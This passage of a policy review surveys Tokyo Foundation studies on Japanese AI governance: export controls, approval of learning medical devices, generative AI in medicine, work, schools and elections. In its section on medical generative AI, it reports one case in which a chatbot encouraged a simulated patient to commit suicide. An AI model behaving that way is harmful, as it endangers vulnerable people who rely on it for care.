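Suzuki is less convinced by how the government chose what to support. It named 20 fields of technology, nearly all already on an American list and some as broad as "space" or "the ocean". He could not tell whether Japan meant to become indispensable or merely to keep up with the United States.

The rivalry between the United States and China may limit Japan's choices. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making technology to China to slow Chinese work on AI and supercomputers. It applied the rules to foreign companies too. Suzuki accepts the aim but doubts that the controls will solve the problem quickly, since China's military rise has many causes. He also warns that tight limits on exports, foreign students and research money would reduce the innovation Japan is trying to protect.

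### Where AI comes in

AI raises particular difficulties in three of the five chapters, but no chapter is about AI as a whole. Most of the recommendations would apply equally to drones, new medicines or quantum computers.

Governments usually apply export controls to products above a certain level of performance and let companies trade the rest freely. Suzuki thinks this suits AI badly because civilian systems are often ahead of military ones and improve through wide use, which supplies more data. Strict controls could hold back a country's own companies and give the lead to China, where the state collects data on a large scale and privacy protection is weaker. He may put too much weight on data. The American restrictions are based on the assumption that computing power also matters a great deal, and Suzuki does not compare its importance with that of data.

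Kishimoto is concerned with the assessments that Japanese ministries write before introducing a regulation. Each ministry assesses its own proposals, no independent body checks the results, and few assessments contain figures. For digital technology and AI, Kishimoto wants the assessments to cover fundamental rights and democracy as well as health, safety and the environment.

Kurokawa gives the most detailed example, which concerns medical devices that use AI. Such a device can go on learning after its sale, and its performance may get better or worse. Japanese law assumed that medical software would keep working as designed, so the maker had to apply for approval again whenever the performance changed. The industry suggested a different procedure, and the government adopted it in a 2020 revision of the law. The regulator now checks a plan of expected changes in advance, and the maker only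 has to report a change that falls within the plan.

Kurokawa infers that the health ministry had too few people with the knowledge to design such a procedure itself. This is the user-side shortage that Anzai describes, here occurring in a regulator. A ministry that relies on companies to explain a technology may adopt the rules those companies want, so Kurokawa recommends more transparent contacts between officials and industry, and advice from a wider range of people.

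### "Connecting personnel"

Shiroyama's next programme was about the people who would do this coordinating. The Tokyo Foundation's *Capacity Development of 'Connecting Personnel' for Science and Technology Innovation Policy* describes them as people who can link research policy with the work of individual ministries, with security policy, and with the review of ethical, legal and social issues. The five researchers who wrote the study all took part, along with Shuko Nakazawa.

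They presented their ideas at an online workshop on 14 March 2025. In *科学技術イノベーション政策を担う「つなぐ人材」とその能力育成*, Shiroyama and Nakazawa (2025) argue that connectors should start with one speciality and widen it gradually, through small successes close to their own work. Researchers have deeper knowledge and officials have more practical experience, so which of them makes the better connector depends on the task. Until now, people have mostly acquired these skills by chance during their careers. Shiroyama and Nakazawa want the two government bodies responsible for civil service personnel to plan how people develop them, with suitable postings and a recognised career path.

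This advice is sensible, but it is not yet a plan. The slides do not estimate how many connectors the government needs or what training them would cost, and they do not mention AI. Nor would ministries have to hire computer scientists to follow the advice, though Anzai had wanted more of them among the users of technology.

### The route into government policy

These recommendations are hard to trace into government policy. The study drew on the roadmap for automated driving, the new procedure for medical devices and the Economic Security Promotion Act, but all three came before it, so it cannot have led to them. The party's 2026 white paper also calls for "strategic indispensability" and stronger coordination between ministries, but Suzuki's ideas had reached policymakers and business by other routes. The business federation Keidanren (2022) published the argument about indispensability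 in its magazine, in nearly the same words, more than a year before the study. Suzuki (2024) developed it further in *経済安全保障から地経学へ* in April 2024, as director of another research body, the Institute of Geoeconomics.

The closest match is a panel that the education ministry set up in May 2024, two months after the study, to consider how it gathers and analyses strategic information about research. Matsuo cites the panel as a sign of growing interest but does not claim to have inspired it. The OECD had been promoting the same idea, and two of its officials had spoken at the Foundation's symposium on science policy in March 2023 (Tokyo Foundation 2023). The ministry could have taken the idea from the OECD, the Foundation or neither. The team presented its proposals on connecting personnel about two weeks before the Foundation suspended its research programmes, which left little time to promote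 them there.

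## Studies of AI in medicine, work, schools and democracy

Researchers in several of these programmes also wrote for readers outside Japan. An archived Tokyo Foundation listing from March 2025 shows nine English-language items on AI and digital issues, published in just over five years.

| Date | Subject | Author or research programme |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | AI in election campaigns | Paul J. Saunders |
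| January 2020 | AI, jobs and inequality | Shigeki Morinobu |
| February 2022 | Computers in schools | Mina Matsumoto's programme |
| May 2022 | Approval of medical AI (two parts) | Hideaki Shiroyama's programme |
| July 2022 | The Foundation's new direction | Yuichiro Anzai |
| September 2023 | Generative AI and work | Richard B. Dasher |
| March 2024 | Digital and green change in companies | Osamu Sudo's programme |
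| October 2024 | Generative AI in medicine | Takanori Fujita's programme |

Anzai's address is only partly about AI, and the March 2024 article does not discuss it. The Foundation seems to have added little since, as that article was still at the top of its *Digital Revolution, Social Transformation through Digitalization* page in April 2026. However, the Foundation announced a webinar for 17 April 2026 on American policy for medical AI and health data under the second Trump administration, and that policy's implications for Japan, according to AI News' *Webinar Scheduled for Friday, April 17* (2026).

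### Medical devices that change after approval

Three of the nine items are about medicine. Two of them make up the Tokyo Foundation's *Delivering on the Promise of Medical AI* (2022). It covers how Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which authorises new drugs and devices, dealt with machine learning.

Japanese law treats software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its failure could affect a patient's life or health. Akio Kurokawa explains in a chapter of the 2024 study that the old approval rules did not suit devices that keep learning after they are sold. Neither the developer nor the regulator can predict exactly how such a device will change, so test results at approval may describe a rather different product from the one a doctor uses a year later. The PMDA also saw early on that it was unclear who would be responsible if learning made a device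 worse, and when patients had to consent to their data being used for training.

Japan started early, and the author asks why its new procedure, in which the regulator approves a plan of changes in advance, did not begin until September 2020. A committee of outside experts at the PMDA set out the problems in a report in December 2017. According to DIA Global Forum, the report contained the first mention in Japan of reviewing AI-based devices. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not publish its proposal until April 2019 but, by the author's account, authorised the first device under the new approach only ten months later, in February 2020. In Japan, 33 months passed between the experts' report and the new procedure.

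The second part of the article blames the way Japan makes rules. The health ministry is supposed to set policy and the PMDA to carry it out, but here the PMDA took the lead, probably because of the shortage of expertise at the ministry that Kurokawa also describes. The agency is not a research institute either, and it relied on university professors. Its own reviewers apply set criteria and cannot evaluate a product for which no criteria exist. The companies developing the products took part in only a few hearings and exchanges of opinion.

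Timing was difficult too. Officials may waste their effort if they write rules before the products take shape, but if they wait, the rules come late.

The FDA also chose to regulate both the product and how its manufacturer selects data, trains and tests the model, monitors it in use and retrains it. In October 2021 it published ten principles for these practices, which it calls Good Machine Learning Practice, with the Canadian and British regulators. The author considers this approach new and different in kind from Japan's.

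The proposed solution is for companies to help write and revise the rules alongside officials and academics, an idea Kurokawa's chapter repeats. Japan had already done this for regenerative medicine, which uses living cells and tissue, and the government created a separate legal category for those products. The author wants protection for the companies' intellectual property, and controls to stop them from lowering the standard of evidence for safety or effectiveness. The controls are much harder to provide, and the author does not explain how they would work.

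The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is rather thin. Japan finished seven months after the United States, which is not long for a change that needed a new law, and the author names no Japanese product that the delay held up. The 2022 article also says there is "no indication" that the talks with companies had any substantive effect. This is hard to reconcile with Kurokawa's chapter, which credits industry with suggesting the new procedure.

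Neither Japan nor the United States has fully dealt with medical devices that keep learning while in use. A document from the HBD steering committee, part of a Japanese-American project on device regulation, quotes Tomohiro Tada, a doctor who runs a Japanese medical AI company, describing this area as still "exploratory" in both countries. Regulators can check a planned update in advance much more easily than they can check what a device will learn from future patients.

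In 2021 the PMDA opened an office for reviewing medical software and started a scheme called DASH for SaMD to bring such products into use sooner, according to Japan Up Close. In April 2026 the health policy institute HGPI (2026) still called for more review capacity at the PMDA to keep up with AI devices, and for more public funding for clinical research on them.

### Three proposals for generative AI in medicine

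By October 2024 the Foundation's researchers had turned to generative AI, which raises a different problem. A regulator can test a diagnostic system on the one job it does, but the same chatbot may write discharge summaries and advise patients. The Tokyo Foundation's *Three proposals for the use of generative AI in the medical field* (2024) came from Takanori Fujita's programme on training people for digital health care outside the big cities.

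The author first wants hospitals to develop more practical uses of generative AI, especially those that reduce staff workload. It had shown results there, but Japanese medicine still used it little. Universal health insurance has given Japan a large amount of data on medical and nursing care, which developers could use to build systems suited to an ageing population. The author is more cautious about clinical uses. Language models could already pass the Japanese and American medical licensing examinations, but the examinations may be a poor test of a doctor, or the models may have seen much similar material online. Their summaries can include details that are not in the patient's record, and in one reported case a chatbot encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide.

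The next proposal is for regions to share staff and systems. Generative AI could help most where doctors are scarce, but those places also tend to lack the money, technicians and infrastructure to run it. Regions would start with projects that have worked elsewhere and that existing staff can manage, and medical societies would help give junior doctors and nurses a minimum level of training. This is the most practical of the three proposals, though it has no cost estimate.

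The last proposal is for regulation that protects patients without stopping innovation. Strict rules could hold back a technology that few hospitals have adopted, but nobody can enforce Japan's guidelines, and the author thinks the risk to patients makes some binding rules essential. Developers would need a lawful way to collect training data. Beyond that, the author follows the World Health Organization in recommending rules at three levels:

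- The government should review how the laws on medical devices and medical practice treat AI, and decide whether developers may train models on public health databases.
- Companies should turn their voluntary guidelines of January 2024 into a system of joint regulation with the state.
- Users, including patients, should have rules for safe use, since a ban on chatbots would be virtually impossible to enforce.

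The legal survey behind this proposal contains a serious mistake about Britain. The author writes that the country has made no move to pass a specific law on AI, but then that it enacted an AI (Regulation) Act in March 2024 and set up an AI Authority. The first statement is closer to the truth, because the "Act" was a private member's bill that lapsed when Parliament dissolved that May. The mistake makes the article an unreliable guide to the British model, which it discusses at length, but does not undermine the case for protecting patients.

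A government research programme has since produced an open Japanese medical language model, SIP-jmed-llm. Its developers report in slides on the PMDA website that it passed the text-only questions of the national medical examination for each year from 2018 to 2022. On average it scored higher than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

The slides also include an example relevant to rural medicine. Few hospitals can give the drug C1 inhibitor concentrate immediately in an emergency, and small rural ones often consider tranexamic acid first. The Japanese model suggested tranexamic acid, but OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did not. The developers chose this example themselves, but it illustrates well why local clinical knowledge matters.

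The PMDA has begun introducing generative AI in its own offices, mainly for administrative work, and staff check the results. Regulation has changed less. Japan's general AI law of 2025 carries no penalties, and language models still fall largely outside the rules for medical devices. *Japan's evolving AI and digital health regulations* (Inoue, 2025), a lawyer's overview, describes a system still "striving to keep pace".

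Fujita's team followed up on the proposals in a final report for the Tokyo Foundation. The team expects Japan to be short about a million health care and welfare workers by 2040. It recommends leaving medical data with the institutions that hold them and mainly regulating how they are used, an approach it calls "exit regulation". The team would build on the regional networks that hospitals already use to exchange records. Many of these networks are struggling to survive, and the team says they need to fit in with the government's new national platform.

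### Generative AI at work

In *Learning to Use a New Tool* (2023), Richard Dasher, who directs Stanford University's US-Asia Technology Management Center, expected generative AI to take over tasks more often than whole jobs. He compared it with the car engine, which took decades to change society and needed an oil industry and paved roads to do so.

The numbers come from a 2023 McKinsey report on the United States, which forecast 12 million changes of occupation by 2030, about 10 million of them involving job losses in lower-paid fields such as food service, sales and office support. Workers in those jobs were up to 14 times more likely to need a new occupation than the best-paid workers. McKinsey also estimated that 21.5 per cent of working hours would be automated by 2030 without generative AI, and 29.5 per cent with it.

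Dasher thought companies would first automate writing that is repetitive and in demand, where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. For example, ChatGPT might draft reports of customer meetings for a salesperson to correct. The company gains only if the salesperson spends the time saved on something more valuable, such as better service. Dasher compared this change to the arrival of calculators in schools, after which pupils needed less rote arithmetic and a better grasp of how to set up a problem. Dasher also thought creative workers would mostly become more productive, and that people would remain responsible for the results.

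Later evidence supports the prediction about writing. *AI and Employment*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, cites a study of ChatGPT in which about 30 per cent of recent use was for work and most users treated it as a writing tool. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) likewise describes companies that use generative AI to speed up near-routine tasks that keep staff from more valuable work. But some of the same companies also use it for valuable work that Dasher did not foresee, such as predicting what experts in other departments would say about a product or document, based on their past writing.

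A research review by Social Finance (2026) concluded that AI "lifts the floor" for less skilled workers, though the effect depends on the context. This finding and the McKinsey forecast could both be true, since a tool that helps a weaker worker do a job better can also let the employer hire fewer people.

Dasher's emphasis on skills has some support from Japan. In the OECD's *Reaping the benefits of AI for performance at work and job quality*, Japanese AI users whose employers both trained them and encouraged them to study on their own were 19.7 percentage points more likely to report that their performance had improved a lot than those who had neither. These are workers' own judgements, and employers may train their keenest staff first. But the OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* warns that some people who lose their jobs will find it hard to move into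 skilled work or to another region, and suggests also creating jobs that use the skills they already have.

Dasher gave no figures for Japan. RIETI (2026) has since tracked generative AI using accounting data from about 87,000 small and medium-sized Japanese firms, and found that the technology does not necessarily spread as steadily as policymakers assume.

The Foundation's own figures on companies cover digital technology more broadly. For *Current Status of Japan's DX/GX Policies and Company Activities* (2024), Sudo's team used public lists from early 2023 to classify 3,686 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. About 10 per cent had a government certificate for digital transformation, and about 10 per cent had joined a government-backed league of companies cutting emissions. Only 3.5 per cent had done both, and the team concluded that companies often treat the two as separate issues.

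On these figures, however, a company that does one is much more likely than average to do the other. If the two were unrelated, about 1 per cent of companies would have done both. The certificate is also a doubtful measure of digital work. Only 4 per cent of information and communications companies had one, perhaps because they saw little need to prove their digital ability.

### Teachers and schools

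By April 2021 the government had largely achieved its aim of giving every schoolchild a computer, at a cost of 460 billion yen. In January 2022 it published a plan to transform teaching by 2030, with lessons suited to each child and a digital record of each child's learning. The Tokyo Foundation's *Is the Digital Transformation of Education a Realistic, Sensible Goal?* (2022), from Mina Matsumoto's earlier programme on the teaching profession, questions whether this will help children learn.

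The paper highlights a government video in which a girl praises her tablet because without it she would have to work everything out in her head. Pupils in Nagoya similarly liked AI drills because they explained mistakes in more detail. Both examples fit poorly with the government's aim of teaching children to think for themselves. The paper also cites an OECD study of 39 countries between 2003 and 2012, which found that countries that had invested less in school computers improved faster on average, after allowing for national income and earlier results. Even in online reading, students did best in countries where they used computers only once or twice a week.

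The study is a fair warning against buying equipment and just hoping it will help. It provides little evidence about AI drills, which respond to each pupil's mistakes and hardly existed in those years. The government did not change its policy. The mission in the Digital Agency's *Education Digital Transformation (DX) Roadmap* (2025) is almost word for word the same as in the 2022 plan.

Two later programmes dealt directly with AI and teachers, and the Foundation's research brochure for fiscal 2024 describes their plans. Lui Yoshida's programme started from the problem that teachers need to understand generative AI but are already overworked. The team planned to survey teachers about their needs, build an online course and keep it up to date, and set up a community and platform where teachers could share what worked. It would then evaluate the course and the platform. Sudo's talk of March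 2025 was part of this project.

Matsumoto's new programme at the Tokyo Foundation, *Teachers in the AI Era*, was more sceptical. The team would review how Japan trains, hires and pays teachers, and would work with education boards in Tokyo to write a guidebook for teaching arithmetic with confidence. It also planned to study how the government's promotion of AI was affecting teachers in Tokyo's primary schools, where it expected AI use to vary widely. The researchers would use AI to produce the guidebook, but they insisted that teachers and children should not leave their thinking to it.

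Hiroaki Miyata's team, in its programme on well-being in education, took nearly the opposite view. It wanted pupils to form their own opinions by talking with generative AI, and planned to test the method in one region.

A search found no survey figures, participant numbers or results from Yoshida's or Matsumoto's programme, and no sign of whether the platform or the guidebook is in use, so it is unclear which approach worked better. Both programmes stopped when the Foundation suspended its research in March 2025. Their focus on teachers was probably right, since Social Finance found that the success of AI in education depends on how schools introduce it and whether teachers support it, as well as on access to the tools.

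### Early warnings about elections and jobs

The two oldest articles appeared before ChatGPT and are mainly of historical interest. In the Tokyo Foundation's *Artificial Democracy?* (2019), Paul J. Saunders of the Center for the National Interest in Washington argued that elections faced digital threats besides Russian interference. American companies spent over 100 billion dollars a year on online advertising, and advertising firms were competing to build AI that could write, test and refine messages for individual people, which political campaigns could also use. Saunders feared that whoever could afford the best AI would routinely win. Even if both sides had it, he feared, their constant competing messages would leave voters more alienated. He called on democracies to act soon but proposed no particular measure.

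His main example does not quite fit the argument. In 2016 Jared Kushner ran a 100-person data team for Donald Trump, which used machine learning and mapped about 20 types of voter to decide where to spend money. Trump won, though his campaign cost half as much as Hillary Clinton's. This suggests that good use of data can make up for a smaller budget, which is almost the opposite of the highest bidder winning.

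A new Japanese party, Team Mirai, has since used AI largely to listen to voters. Its founder, the software engineer Takahiro Anno, came fifth of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without a party's backing. According to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy*, people have spent about 8,000 hours talking to the party's AI interviewer since 2025. AI can still influence voters less visibly when they choose to consult a chatbot, without a campaign targeting them. Researchers at Stanford APARC, who studied AI as a voting adviser in Japan, warn users about its biases and blind spots.

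Shigeki Morinobu (2020), who leads the Foundation's work on tax and social security, feared in *Outlook 2020* that AI would replace many office workers and enrich the few people who controlled it, and that populist politicians might exploit the resulting anger. He thought only the state could prevent this, by strengthening tax and social security systems and improving digital skills. He also wanted AI to acquire an "ethical, human-friendly mindset" by learning from big data on people's daily habits and preferences. He did not discuss who would hold this data, which is much the same information that Saunders feared campaigns would use to manipulate voters.
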